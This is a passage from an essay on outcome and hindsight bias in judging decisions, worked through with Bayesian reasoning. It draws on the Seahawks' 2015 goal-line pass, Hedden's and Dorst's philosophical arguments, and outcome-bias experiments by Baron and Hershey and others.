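*Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments, with 80 and 255 participants, that tested whether people learn in this uneven way. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, participants imagined they were mining for gold and chose repeatedly between a yellow mine and a green one, receiving either gold or plain rocks. The researchers varied the behaviour of hidden agents that could interfere with the results. A rational miner should learn less from a result,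 whether gold or rocks, if an agent probably caused it. Participants did this for both kinds of result, as the researchers' Bayesian model predicted.

Someone who judges a manager's record faces the same problem as the participants who judged the mines, because both must separate a stable quality from interference. In *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, another study with hidden agents, participants knew whether an agent could cause good results, bad results or both, but never whether it had caused a particular one. Children attributed results to the agents more often than adolescents and adults did, yet they may have relied on those attributions less when judging their own choices. So people who attribute a result to an outside cause may not fully adjust their judgment for it.

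Ordinary evaluators also don't know what the outside causes are or how often they operate, so they can dismiss as luck any result that doesn't fit their feelings about the person. A fair evaluator estimates how common such causes are before hearing the result. If she later learns that a storm struck and would have ruined the project whatever the manager chose, the likelihood ratio is 1, provided the storm was no more likely after an unsound decision than after a sound one. A manager who scheduled outdoor work in hurricane season can't use the hurricane as an excuse, because the choice of dates made one more likely.

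### Three errors of resulting

Lowering one's opinion of a decision after a failure can be perfectly rational, so resulting needs a narrower definition than "judging by results". Measured against Bayes' rule, it covers three errors:

1. changing one's opinion of a decision when the likelihood ratio is 1;
2. changing it by more than the likelihood ratio allows;
3. letting the result replace available evidence about the reasoning.

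If a reviewer already knows that the bypass patient's risk was 8%, and knows everything else the surgeon knew, the patient's death gives him no reason to think worse of the surgeon's recommendation.

If sound decisions succeed 80% of the time and unsound ones 50%, an evaluator who lowers her confidence that a decision was sound from 70% to 10% after one failure has updated too much. She has treated the failure as if its likelihood ratio were about 0.05. Even if unsound decisions always failed, the ratio would be 0.2, so no assumption about how often they fail could justify her conclusion.

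The remaining error is to ignore other evidence, which an evaluator can do even when she gives the result exactly the right weight. Suppose a file on her desk records careful reasoning that is ten times as likely to accompany a sound decision as an unsound one. If she leaves it unread and updates only on the failure, she ends at a 48% probability that the decision was sound. If she reads it, she should end at about 90% or higher, because the failure is weaker evidence once she knows the reasoning. At a 2019 conference that Wharton reported on, Duke said that people who know the quality of an outcome feel that "we know what we need to know about the underlying decision-making".

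The chief executive who regretted firing his president made this mistake in judging his own decision. After Duke drew out how the company had reached it, the other executives in the room all agreed that the process had been thoughtful and the decision reasonable. He had known those facts all along but stopped considering them when sales fell.

### Investigating only the failures

As the earlier example showed, investigating a failure is more likely to uncover an unsound decision than investigating a success. But an organisation that studies only its failures will also learn the wrong lessons from them.

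Imagine that 100 employees take a 20% chance of $1,000 and another 100 take a 90% chance of $100. About 80 of the first group and 10 of the second will win nothing. An inquiry into these 90 failures will find that about 89% of the employees had taken the long shot, and it will probably recommend the safe option. If the first group follows that advice, its average winnings will fall from $200 to $90. The inquiry could have avoided this by also looking at the successes, which included about 20 prizes of $1,000.

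An evaluator who studies only failures also can't work out how much a failure shows about the decision behind it. She needs to know how often sound decisions fail, so she has to count the sound decisions that succeeded as well. If investigators find that half of all failed projects skipped an outside review, they can't tell whether outside reviews help until they know what share of successful projects skipped them.

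A reviewer who receives only failed cases can also count the failure twice. If he learned from past inquiries that about half of the decisions in such cases are sound, that figure already accounts for failure, so he should not lower it further because the current project failed.

Bad decisions that succeed are the most likely to escape attention. Duke gives the example of someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely. No reasonable person would take this as proof of good driving, but nobody investigates a safe arrival either, so the driver may well do it again.

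### The pass from the one-yard line

Duke's main example of resulting is Pete Carroll's call in the 2015 Super Bowl. Carroll's team, the Seattle Seahawks, trailed the New England Patriots 28–24 with 26 seconds left. They needed a touchdown, had three plays to score it, and could stop the clock once with a timeout. Nearly everyone expected Carroll to give the ball to Marshawn Lynch, one of the best runners in the sport. Carroll called a pass instead, and Malcolm Butler of the Patriots intercepted it.

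Duke says that opponents had intercepted none of the 66 passes attempted from the one-yard line that season. The 66 looks like a slip, because Grantland's *Super Bowl Wrap-up* counted 108 passes, with 66 touchdowns and no interceptions. Fantasy Index's *Seattle's goal-line gaffe* (2015) also found no interceptions in 335 passing plays from inside the three-yard line, including attempts at extra points.

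One season without an interception does not mean the risk was zero. If the true rate were 2%, a season of 108 passes would have no interceptions about 11% of the time. Duke puts the rate over the previous fifteen seasons at about 2%, while *There Was a 3.1% Chance of an Interception* (Goldner, 2015) puts it at 3.1% since 2000. Running also carried risk. Grantland found that, over five seasons, teams lost the ball on 1.9% of passes from the one-yard line and 1.5% of runs, and scored on 50.1% of the passes and 54.1% of the runs.

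On a single play, a run was slightly better. The argument for passing depends on the clock, which keeps going after a failed run but stops after an incomplete pass. Seattle could therefore fit in three plays if one of them was a pass, but perhaps only two if it ran every time. *In Partial Defense of the Seahawks' Play Calling*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, compares the possible sequences. It assumes that a run scores 85% of the time, and that a pass scores 50% of the time and is intercepted 1% of the time. On those assumptions, two runs would win the game 97.75% of the time, and a pass followed by two runs 97.90%. Running first, passing second and running third would do better still.

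An 85% chance of scoring on a run is far above the league's record. If a run scores 54% of the time, and a pass scores 50% of the time and loses the ball 3% of the time, the same method gives a chance of winning of about 79% for two runs, 87% for passing first and 89% for passing second. But Goldner points out that the Patriots would have expected a pass after a failed run. Princeton CITP allows for this by supposing that a second-play pass scores only 25% of the time and loses the ball 2% of the time. In that case, passing second wins only about 84% of the time, and Carroll's plan to pass first was the best of the three.

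In *Should the Seahawks Have Run?*, Anderson (2026) built a fuller model that works backward from the last possible play and includes fumbles and tackles behind the line. Its inputs are rough estimates that favour running, with a 60% chance of scoring on a run and 45% on a pass. In the model, Seattle has to use its timeout after a failed run, which leaves it with a 69% chance of winning, compared with 81% after an incomplete pass. Passing wins 84.30% of the time and running 84.15%. Anderson assumes a 5% risk of interception and says that running becomes better at about 7% or 8%. His results imply a lower threshold of about 5.3%, because each extra percentage point of interception risk reduces Seattle's chance of winning if it passes by about half a point. That threshold is still above the historical interception rate.

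Goldner thinks Seattle should probably have run, and estimates that this would have improved its chances by about 5.6%. That is exactly the gap between his success rates for one run (53.9%) and one pass (48.3%), so the estimate appears to leave out the later plays. Grantland has a better objection, that league averages ignore the teams. Seattle was the second-best team in the league at short, powerful runs, and the Patriots were the worst at stopping them. But Lynch had scored on only 5 of his 12 attempts from one yard out over three seasons. Neither Goldner nor Grantland thinks the pass was the worst call ever, and together the figures support calling it defensible. Duke claims a little more than the figures show when she calls it a good decision.

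An outsider can fairly infer something from the interception about things that only Carroll knew. Suppose she knows the league's figures, has not heard his explanation and is 80% confident that the call was sound. Suppose also that opponents intercept 3% of passes after sound calls and 6% after unsound ones, because a coach who decides badly is more likely to miss signs that the defence is ready. The interception then halves the odds that the call was sound, from 4:1 to 2:1, and her confidence should fall to 67%. For it to fall to 20%, she would have to believe that opponents intercept about half of all passes after unsound calls. Even if they intercepted every one, her confidence should not fall below 11%.

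A result is also stronger evidence about a decision when the decision was surprising. A coach who passes up the obvious choice, like a goalkeeper who dives to the unlikely side, probably has a reason, and the result is some evidence about whether that reason was good. A failed run by Lynch would have been weaker evidence about Carroll's judgment, since almost any coach would have called it. So the critics were entitled to react somewhat more strongly to a failed pass than to a failed run, but not nearly as strongly as they did.

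Carroll then gave his reasons, which outsiders can examine directly, so the result adds much less evidence about his decision. *The stunning play that secured the Patriots' win over the Seahawks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he thought the Patriots had too many big defenders near the line for a run to work well. He meant the pass "really to waste a play", with runs to follow if it failed. Grantland questions whether the Patriots' line-up favoured a pass, because they had three cornerbacks, the players who cover receivers, against Seattle's three receivers. Also, the man Seattle threw to, Ricardo Lockette, had caught only 18 passes in four seasons. Both points would count against the call even if Lockette had scored.

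We don't know how well the play had worked in practice or whether Seattle's coaches had considered that the Patriots might recognise it. The Star Tribune's *That last call* reports that Butler had practised against that formation, so the interception is modest evidence that the coaches underestimated how well the Patriots had prepared. That evidence is weaker if, as Goldner thinks, a better throw or a more forceful run by Lockette would have led to a touchdown or, at worst, an incomplete pass.

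Not every harsh critic of the pass was resulting. The Star Tribune's columnist argued that Lynch had about a 99% chance of scoring if he got up to three attempts. If that was right, the pass was a bad decision however it turned out. But the columnist may have overestimated the odds, because Lynch would have needed about a 78% chance of scoring on each attempt. At the league's rate of 54%, he would have scored about 90% of the time, if there was time for all three runs.

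Grantland cites a model in which the interception raised the Patriots' chance of winning from 12% to 99%, perhaps the largest swing from a single play in the league's history. The swing measures how much the play mattered to the game. It doesn't make the interception stronger evidence about the call, because the likelihood ratio would have been the same in a practice match. The interception also spared the Patriots' coach, Bill Belichick, from scrutiny. He had let the clock run down instead of using a timeout to save time for a reply, a choice that Grantland calls "downright baffling". Goldner suspects that if Seattle had scored, people would have ridiculed Belichick instead.

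## Whether results still count when all the information is known

Even if Pete Carroll had published everything he knew before the interception, down to his practice notes, an outsider who read it all could still be unsure whether it supported a pass. Goldner and Anderson worked from much the same facts about the play, yet Goldner thinks Seattle should probably have run, while passing comes out slightly ahead in Anderson's model.

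The earlier proof that an outcome adds nothing to full information assumed that the evaluator also knows the rule for judging a choice from that information. Few evaluators can apply that rule without any doubt. Hedden's first argument concerned evidence the evaluator has not seen, and his second is based on this doubt.

### Doubt about what the evidence supports

His clearest case comes from logic. A mathematician has some true premises and knows that they entail either a claim or its negation, but she can't work out which. She then learns from a reliable source that the claim is true. She should conclude that the premises entail it, because true premises cannot entail a falsehood. She already had all the premises, but she learned from the result what follows from them.

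In another case, a man has raw data on exposure to a chemical and a rare cancer. He tries to run a multiple regression, a standard way of estimating how one thing depends on several others, but he can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives a probability of cancer after exposure of 0.999, and the other gives 0.001. He thinks each version is equally likely to be right, so he is 50% confident that a particular exposed person will get the cancer. He then learns that she did. Hedden says that the man should become more confident in the first version, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

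$$P(\text{first version} \mid \text{cancer}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.999}{0.5 \times 0.999 + 0.5 \times 0.001} = 0.999$$

The data have not changed, but his estimate of how strongly they pointed to cancer has gone from 0.5 to about 0.998.

One case is decisive here only because the two versions differ so much. If they gave 0.10 and 0.06, one cancer would raise his confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 62.5%, and one healthy person would lower it to about 49%. He would do better to look up the formula. If the 0.001 version turned out to be right, he should treat the cancer as a rare event and stop counting it against that figure.

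Most practical judgments have no formula. Hedden points out that people weigh the simplicity of an explanation against how well it fits the facts, and can be unsure how much weight each deserves. Suppose a physician has to choose between one disease that explains most of a patient's symptoms and two that together explain them all. If the patient turns out to have the single disease, the physician has some evidence that simplicity deserved more weight than she gave it.

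The same kind of doubt can change a verdict on a decision. Suppose an evaluator of the bypass operation has seen everything the surgeon saw, and is 90% confident that it supported a 5% risk of death. She allows a 10% chance that a better reading of the same notes and scans would have given 40%, which is above the one-third risk at which the operation stops adding years on average. If the patient dies, her confidence that the recommendation was sound should fall from 90% to about 53%:

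$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.045}{0.085} \approx 0.53$$

If he survives, it should rise to about 93%.

A death should change an evaluator's estimate less when she is less uncertain about what risk the evidence supports. If the evidence is well calibrated, the expected degree of support rises after a death by its variance divided by its mean, as before. An evaluator who thinks the file supports a risk of 8%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, should therefore raise her estimate only to 8.5%.

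### Trusting a better reasoner and trusting the result

Higher-order evidence is evidence about what one's evidence supports. Suppose a respected cardiologist reads the surgeon's file before the operation and says it indicates a much higher risk than the evaluator had thought. Most philosophers who write on the subject think the evaluator should then consider death more likely, even though the cardiologist has told her nothing new about the patient. Hedden proves that anyone who accepts this must also accept his view of outcomes.

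Let $H$ be the event, and let $N$ be the claim that the evidence supports $H$ to some degree higher than the evaluator's present confidence. If learning $N$ should make her more confident of $H$, then

$$P(H \mid N) = \frac{P(H \wedge N)}{P(N)} > P(H)$$

Multiplying both sides by $P(N)$ and dividing by $P(H)$ gives

$$\frac{P(H \wedge N)}{P(H)} = P(N \mid H) > P(N)$$

So learning that the event happened should make her more confident that the evidence supported it, by the same factor that learning the evidence supported it would raise her estimate of the event's probability. In the bypass example, the evaluator puts the chance of death at 8.5% beforehand. Learning that 40% was the correct reading would multiply that chance by about 4.7. Learning that the patient died multiplies the probability of the 40% reading by the same factor, from 10% to 47%.

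Evidence other than outcomes also has this double role. Hedden and Dorst (2021) argue in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence* that, on standard assumptions, almost all evidence is partly evidence about what it is rational to think.

Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, reaches Hedden's conclusion by a similar route, while stipulating that the evaluator knows for certain what the evidence was. In his example, a fan who has read everything about a fictional basketball star's choice between Cleveland and Miami expects him to stay in Cleveland, but the star leaves for Miami. Bronfman argues that ideal reasoning from the fan's evidence deserves at least as much deference as a real expert, who may miss a connection or lose track of a consequence. The fan should therefore think a move to Miami more likely if the evidence favours it than if it does not. By the ordinary rule for testing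 hypotheses, the move is then some evidence that the fan misjudged what he had read.

A fan who made the wrong prediction may answer that the evidence was misleading. Bronfman replies with an example of two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. An observer who doesn't know which coin she is watching sees ten heads in a row, which a fair coin can produce. If she began 99.99% sure that the coin was fair, she may still reasonably believe it is, but she should now be only about 91% sure. Similarly, the fan may keep his opinion of the evidence after one surprise, but he should hold it a little less firmly.

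Bronfman also imagines two lists of predictions, one produced by good reasoning from shared evidence and the other by poor reasoning. Observers don't know which is which. If one list proves much more accurate over time, they gain evidence that it came from the good reasoning, and even the first disagreement between the lists must provide a little of that evidence. Poor reasoning can still produce better predictions by luck. For example, a superstitious theory about lottery numbers would do well if someone had happened to rig the lottery to match it.

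He allows some exceptions. In one, passengers on a sinking ship share evidence about whether the only liferaft will reach the shore. If the evidence is encouraging, most of them will get in, and crowding makes the raft slightly less likely to arrive. If this effect were strong enough, a safe arrival would be evidence that the passengers had less reason to expect one.

Using the result to criticise someone's reasoning can also seem unfair, because that person had to reason without knowing it. Bronfman thinks the criticism may still be correct, but that the critic should admit she might well have reasoned the same way. Similarly, in the bypass case, the death makes it more likely that the file supported a 40% risk, but if most competent surgeons would also have estimated 5% from the file, the evaluator has learned little about this surgeon's competence.

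### Whether an ideal reasoner would have such doubts

A critic of Hedden can object that being unsure what one's evidence supports is itself a failure of rationality. Facts about what evidence supports seem to be knowable by reason alone, so a perfect reasoner would presumably know them all. Standard Bayesian models already assume this for logic, because they give every logical truth a probability of 1. A reasoner who is already certain what the evidence supports can't learn anything about that support from the result.

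Hedden calls this a powerful argument and gives two replies. First, he denies that perfect logic would be enough. A reasoner who never makes a deductive mistake can prove every logical truth, but she may be unable to deduce how much a theory's simplicity matters compared with its fit with the data. Hedden thinks the basic truths of ethics may also not follow from obvious premises.

His other reply is that an ideal reasoner should doubt even some of her logic. In an example he takes from the philosopher David Christensen, such a reasoner correctly proves a complex theorem, then learns that her coffee contained a drug that causes 99% of people to make subtle logical mistakes without noticing. She is immune, but it would be unreasonable for her to be sure of that, so she should not be certain of the theorem either.

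The first reply seems safer, because a critic could define an ideal reasoner as always certain of her own perfection. Hedden doesn't claim to have settled the question, but evaluators of real decisions don't need it settled, because if only a perfect reasoner may ignore the result, a hospital reviewer can't ignore it. Hedden adds that if hindsight bias is irrational only because people are not logically omniscient, it is much less embarrassing for them than psychologists have supposed.

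### A bet with known odds

Hedden's second argument doesn't apply when everyone knows the odds. A fair roulette wheel with a single zero has 18 red pockets out of 37, so the evidence supports red to degree 18/37, or about 48.6%. The gambler and the evaluator both know this, so the evaluator's estimate of how strongly the evidence supported red has zero variance, and it is still 18/37 after red wins. The second argument therefore can't justify her in thinking better of the bet because it won. Neither can the first, since the gambler had no private information.

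Stating the odds removes the doubt only for people who understand them. Sanchirico makes this point about Baron and Hershey's experiment with the two decks of cards. Judging by a questionnaire they filled in afterwards, many participants did not understand the probability theory behind the choice. They may have thought that the student who chose the deck understood something they didn't, which would have made it rational to judge him partly by the result. A single bet on red is much easier to understand, so it is a better test of whether people give results unjustified weight.

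### Gerken's defence of the psychologists

In *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, Gerken (2024) replies that psychologists have not overlooked Hedden's points. He restates them as two principles and argues that researchers often recognise these principles, use them in explanations, and rely on them when designing and interpreting studies. He concludes that ample evidence supports the existence of both biases, and that psychologists do not generally mistake reasonable judgments for errors.

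Baron and Hershey's experiments support his case. Participants had the decision maker's information, so they had little need to infer it from the result. In cases such as the bypass operation, the stated odds also left little doubt about which choice that information supported. Someone who knows that the risk of death was 8% and still rates the surgeon lower because the patient died can't easily appeal to Hedden.

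These precautions may not have worked completely. Sanchirico suggests that participants could have imagined a physician who knew more about the patient than the statistics covered, or who drew on her medical training. Hedden's first argument would then apply even where the experimenters had stated the odds.

Gerken's reply is weaker for studies of hindsight bias that use long written cases without stated odds. In the railway experiment, participants had to decide for themselves how strongly the file pointed to a derailment. Giving everyone the same file controls for differences in information, but it doesn't remove participants' uncertainty about what the file supports. It is therefore reasonable for them to think the derailment was somewhat more likely after learning that it happened, and the researchers need to estimate how large this increase should be before they can call the rest a bias.

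Gerken and Hedden disagree partly about what "hindsight bias" means. Hedden counts any upward shift as hindsight bias, and argues that many such shifts are rational. He agrees that people can shift too far, or shift because they want closure or need to protect their self-esteem. If the term means only an excessive shift, both can be right that experiments have found hindsight bias, as Gerken says, and that a shift alone does not prove it, as Hedden says.

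Sanchirico adds that correcting hindsight bias could make people's judgments less accurate, even if a well-controlled experiment had shown that the bias was real. This is because people may also give outcomes less weight than they rationally should, and hindsight bias may happen to offset that error.

### One's own earlier estimate and someone else's

Sanchirico separates two questions that studies of hindsight often treat as one. One is what a person would have thought without knowing the outcome. In a well-known experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told a particular ending thought it had been more likely than other participants did, even though Fischhoff had asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Sanchirico considers this a clear mistake, because they were supposed to leave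 the outcome out of their estimates.

The two-step inference from the urn example is legitimate for the other question, which is what someone else knew or should have known. In Sanchirico's extreme case, the defendant knows everything, so if an accident happened, the defendant must have known that it would. The inference is weaker for anyone who knows less.

Sanchirico says that the outcome would add nothing if the evaluator had all of the decision-maker's information. This is right if the evaluator wants to know what the decision-maker knew. But if she is unsure what the decision-maker should have concluded from that information, Hedden's argument shows that she can still learn from the outcome.

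In *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, Dorst (2024) goes further and argues that people can be rational even when they revise their view of their own earlier opinion. He asks readers to estimate how confident his brother is that Dorst likes broccoli. Suppose a reader says 60%. When Dorst reveals that he does like it, the reader should raise that estimate, perhaps to 80% or 90%, because the brother probably had some idea of the truth.

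Dorst thinks that people stand in a similar relation to their own past opinions. Someone who says she is 75% confident that a politician is too old to campaign well can't be sure that 75% is exactly right. If she also trusts her judgment, she should think that her real level of confidence, whatever it was, tended to be higher for true claims than for false ones. Let $X$ be that level of confidence in a claim $e$, and let $1_e$ be 1 if $e$ is true and 0 if it is false. The covariance of two quantities is positive when they tend to be high together, and here it is

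$$\operatorname{Cov}(X, 1_e) = E[X \cdot 1_e] - E[X]\,P(e) = P(e)\,\big(E[X \mid e] - E[X]\big)$$

So learning $e$ should raise her estimate of how confident she was if and only if the covariance is positive. Dorst concludes that only people who distrust their own judgment, or claim to know their own opinions perfectly, can avoid this shift.

He accepts that no shift is justified when a person knows exactly what she thought, as with a fair coin, and mentions some experimental evidence that clear odds reduce or remove hindsight bias. He also says that people may shift by more than they should. In his own example, the average rises from 60% to 70%. If the person's real levels of confidence were well calibrated, a rise that large would require a standard deviation of about 24 points. She would have to be as unsure as someone who couldn't tell whether she had been about 36% or about 84% confident.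 If she was only unsure whether it was 55% or 65%, the estimate should rise by less than half a point.

One commenter on Dorst's essay objected that a forecaster should recall a forecast by copying the number she gave. If she gave probabilities in 2022 for the next presidential election and later adjusts her memory of them in light of events, she will look better than she was, and nobody will be able to assess her record. Another commenter denied that an honestly stated number has any "real" opinion behind it, and added that learning the answers to an exam does not entitle people to say they really knew them at the time.

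Dorst answered that the result is a theorem, so a critic must reject one of its assumptions, and that it is unrealistic to assume people know exactly how confident they were. He added that the shift leads to an overestimate only if the first number was accurate. This is a fair defence of revising one's view of an unclear opinion, but it doesn't help establish which number the forecaster wrote down, which anyone judging her accuracy needs to know.

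Forgetting the number doesn't make the argument work either. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein et al., 2016) uses the term "memory design" for studies in which participants make a judgment and later try to recall it. Suppose a participant gave 60% to half of the events that later happened and 80% to the other half, and can't remember which was which. Her best guess is 70% each time, which is too high for half of them and too low for the rest, but right on average. A participant who knew her own forecasting habits would therefore not overstate her earlier forecasts on average, unless the researchers had picked unusually surprising events.

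People also seem to answer questions about what they expected differently from questions about how foreseeable the outcome was. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants recalled their expectations as about 7 points closer to the outcome than they had been, but their ratings of how foreseeable it was fell by about 13 points once they knew the outcome. Hedden's and Dorst's arguments both predict an upward shift, so neither can explain the drop.

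## Whether people give results more weight than they deserve

In *Either a medal or a corporal*, Lipshitz (1989) asked officers in the Israel Defense Forces to judge four versions of the same military case. The decision maker either obeyed his orders or disobeyed them to do what the situation properly called for, and his decision either succeeded or failed. The officers considered the successful decisions more justified, believed they came from better decision processes, and thought more highly of the people who made them.

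The versions were otherwise identical, so the result itself must have changed the officers' opinions. That change may have been reasonable, because a commander who disobeys orders may have seen something that neither his superiors nor a reader of the case can see. Success makes it more likely that he read the situation correctly, so by Bayes' rule the officers should think somewhat better of his decision.

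Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, objected that research of this kind had not shown that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also called *Judgment by Outcomes*, gave two answers, one of which was that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. An example of the ordinary fallacy is concluding that it rained because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet. The probabilistic version is presumably to conclude that a decision was probably good because good decisions usually turn out well and this one did.

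That argument can indeed fail. If only 10% of decisions are sound, and sound ones succeed 80% of the time and unsound ones 50%, a success raises the probability that a decision was sound only to 15%. But it does raise it, and a critic of the 1989 study needs nothing more than that. Lipshitz's other answer, that people can study judgment by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias, is more convincing. Officers who expect their superiors to judge them by results will probably act differently, whether or not their superiors are being rational. This answer leaves open whether the officers in his study gave the result too much weight. (His critics replied again the same year.)

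To show that people give a result too much weight, a researcher has to know how much weight it deserves. One method is to tell participants everything relevant that the decision maker knew, so that the result deserves none. Another is to work out how much the result should change each participant's opinion and compare that with how much it does. The researcher also has to ask about the decision itself. Lipshitz's officers allocated rewards and punishments as well, but these don't necessarily show what the officers thought of the decision, because someone can have good reasons to reward success without thinking the decision behind it was better.

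### Telling participants everything

Baron and Hershey used the first method. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). The descriptions gave the probabilities, and the instructions asked participants to judge the quality of the thinking. These are the average ratings for the seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result:

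| Decision | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass operation, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Bypass operation, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver operation, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver operation, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Ordering a test that cannot change the treatment | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Choosing between two tests, result points to disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 |
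| Choosing between two tests, result points to disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 |

The average difference was 0.70. Participants rated the success higher in 44% of the pairs and the failure higher in 9%, and rated the two the same in the rest. Each participant judged both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the design probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

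The cases about choosing between two tests are useful because they have a correct answer. A patient is equally likely to have disease A, which surgery always cures, or disease B, which treatment cures a third of the time. The first test identifies 92% of patients with A and 80% of those with B, and the second identifies 86% and 98%. Their chances of leading to a cure are

$$0.5 \times 0.92 + 0.5 \times 0.80 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.5 \times 0.86 + 0.5 \times 0.98 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.593$$

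The tests are equally good, so the right rating for choosing either is 0. Participants' ratings were close to 0 when the patient recovered but more than a point away when the treatment failed.

But few people would do this sum in their heads, and someone unsure which test is better can reasonably take a failure as a small sign that the physician chose the worse one. In the second experiment, 41 participants gave ratings on a scale from −30 to 30, and many evidently could not use the stated odds. One case involved the X-ray that could not raise the probability of cancer enough to justify treatment. Physicians who ordered it received average ratings of 16.8 if the patient did not have cancer and 11.2 if she did. Those who rightly did not order it received −1.0 and −9.3.

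Participants may also have doubted that they knew everything the physician knew. Baron and Hershey accept this possibility, but say the judgment would still be biased if the participant had no good reason for the doubt. Most people do have a good reason, since a real physician knows more about a case than a paragraph can hold. In the first experiment, the result had a larger effect when a physician made the decision (0.80) than when the patient did (0.48), as one would expect if participants credited physicians with private knowledge. The difference was proportionally much smaller in the second experiment, where the effects on the longer scale were 4.97 for physicians' decisions about surgery and 4.15 for patients'.

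Gambles on a fair roulette wheel avoid this difficulty because there is nothing to know beyond the stated odds. In the third experiment, 40 participants rated choices such as taking an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. That choice received an average rating of 7.5 when the man won and −6.5 when he lost. Across four pairs of gambles, winning raised the rating by an average of 9.91 points. This is about twice the effect for surgery on the same scale, although the participants were different and had less information besides the result. If suspicions about hidden knowledge had caused the whole effect in the medical cases, the effect should have nearly disappeared for the gambles.

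Participants even took account of results that never happened. They gave a man who took the certain $200 an average rating of 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble, and 9.3 if he would have won $300. One possible cause is that a result draws attention to whichever argument it seems to confirm. For instance, a death during surgery makes the risk of death seem a stronger argument against operating. Baron and Hershey tested this explanation by asking participants to rate the importance of each argument. The result affected those ratings for physicians' decisions about surgery and for gambles taken, but not for patients' decisions, medical tests or gambles declined. Attention can therefore explain only part of the effect.

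Baron and Hershey questioned eight participants after the first experiment. Seven said that outcomes should not count, and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored outcomes, but all four had given higher ratings to successes on average. In the fourth experiment, the researchers discarded ratings from people who thought outcomes should count. The remaining effect of outcomes on ratings was statistically significant but small, at 2.9 points on the 60-point scale. One person who thought outcomes should count wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

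### A loser who decided better

The fifth experiment went further by making the unlucky decision maker the better one. It used the game with the ordinary deck and the mystery deck, in which a red card wins the student and his classmate $20 each. In every version he chose one deck and then the other, and either won or lost both times. Before and after learning this, the 111 participants, all from a class that Baron taught, said what it would take for them to let him make two more choices on their behalf.

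A student who starts with the mystery deck and wins has about a two-thirds chance of drawing another red card from it. Switching to the ordinary deck lowers his chance of winning $20 to one half, an expected loss of about $3.33 for each person paid on the draw. If his first card is black, the chance of a red card from the mystery deck falls to one third, so switching raises the expected payment by the same amount. A student who switches after losing therefore makes a better second choice than one who switches after winning.

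Of the 29 participants who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let him decide and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 less. The pattern was similar, though weaker, when the student started with the ordinary deck.

Sanchirico doubted this experiment because participants who did not understand the probabilities may have assumed that the student did. A few participants did notice that the mystery deck could teach them something. Many others wrote that they could not judge the student because everything was luck, and some comments denied that the result mattered even where it seemed to have influenced the answer. People who believe a result is pure luck have no reason to change their minds about the chooser, so Sanchirico's explanation does not fit them well.

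### The bypass operation in larger samples

Twenty students are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass cases online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version and so could not copy an earlier rating. The operation killed 8% of patients in every version, and participants had to answer a question about that figure correctly before continuing. The average ratings of successes and failures differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on who made the decision. The original differences were 0.21 and 0.53, but the two sets of figures are hard to compare because the study designs differed.

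Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). However, participants gave this opinion after reading about the result, and Aiyer and colleagues found that the result affected it. Those who said this after reading about a success may therefore have differed from those who said it after reading about a failure, which is a reason for some caution about the figure.

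In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave 2,058 Americans the physician's version as part of a much longer survey. They changed the risk as well as the result. People who read that the operation succeeded were told that 8% of patients die from it, while people who read that the patient died were told 2%. On the scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.66 for the success and 0.88 for the failure. When the same people judged the same versions again a few weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

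Participants gave the lower rating to the decision that was better on the stated figures. The operation offers an average of 14.7 years without pain at a 2% risk, compared with 13.8 at an 8% risk. The difference of 0.78 points between the ratings understates the effect of the result, because whatever credit participants gave for the lower risk made the difference smaller.

However, a death at the lower stated risk also gives a sceptical reader more reason to suspect that the physician knew something else, which the question did not rule out. Suppose such a reader allows a 5% chance that he had seen signs putting this patient's risk at 40%, and otherwise accepts the stated risk. A death raises that 5% to about 21% if the stated risk is 8%, and to about 51% if it is 2%, because a death is harder to explain as bad luck when the stated risk is lower. A reader with even this small initial doubt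 could reasonably rate the physician lower. For this reason, the roulette gambles are better evidence of a bias, although the sample was far smaller.

Toubia and colleagues also had a language model answer as each participant, based on that person's other answers. These simulated participants all approved of the operation, and its outcome made no significant difference to their ratings. The researchers wonder whether the simulated answers reflect more trust in doctors than people have, since the simulated participants were also much more willing than people to accept a risky vaccine.

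### Comparing people with their own Bayesian answers

Experiments of this kind can show a bias only when the result deserves no weight. Evaluators outside the laboratory rarely have all the facts, so they should usually give the result some weight. A rating on a seven-point scale can't show whether they gave it too much, because the rating can't be checked against Bayes' rule.

Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, made that comparison for judgments of auditors, who check companies' financial statements. Earlier studies had found that people think an auditor is more likely to have been negligent after they learn of a bad outcome. Many researchers concluded that this knowledge biased people against auditors, and some looked for ways to reduce its influence. Peecher and Piercey point out that people generally should judge an auditor more harshly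 after a bad outcome, so they asked whether people's opinions moved too far or not far enough.

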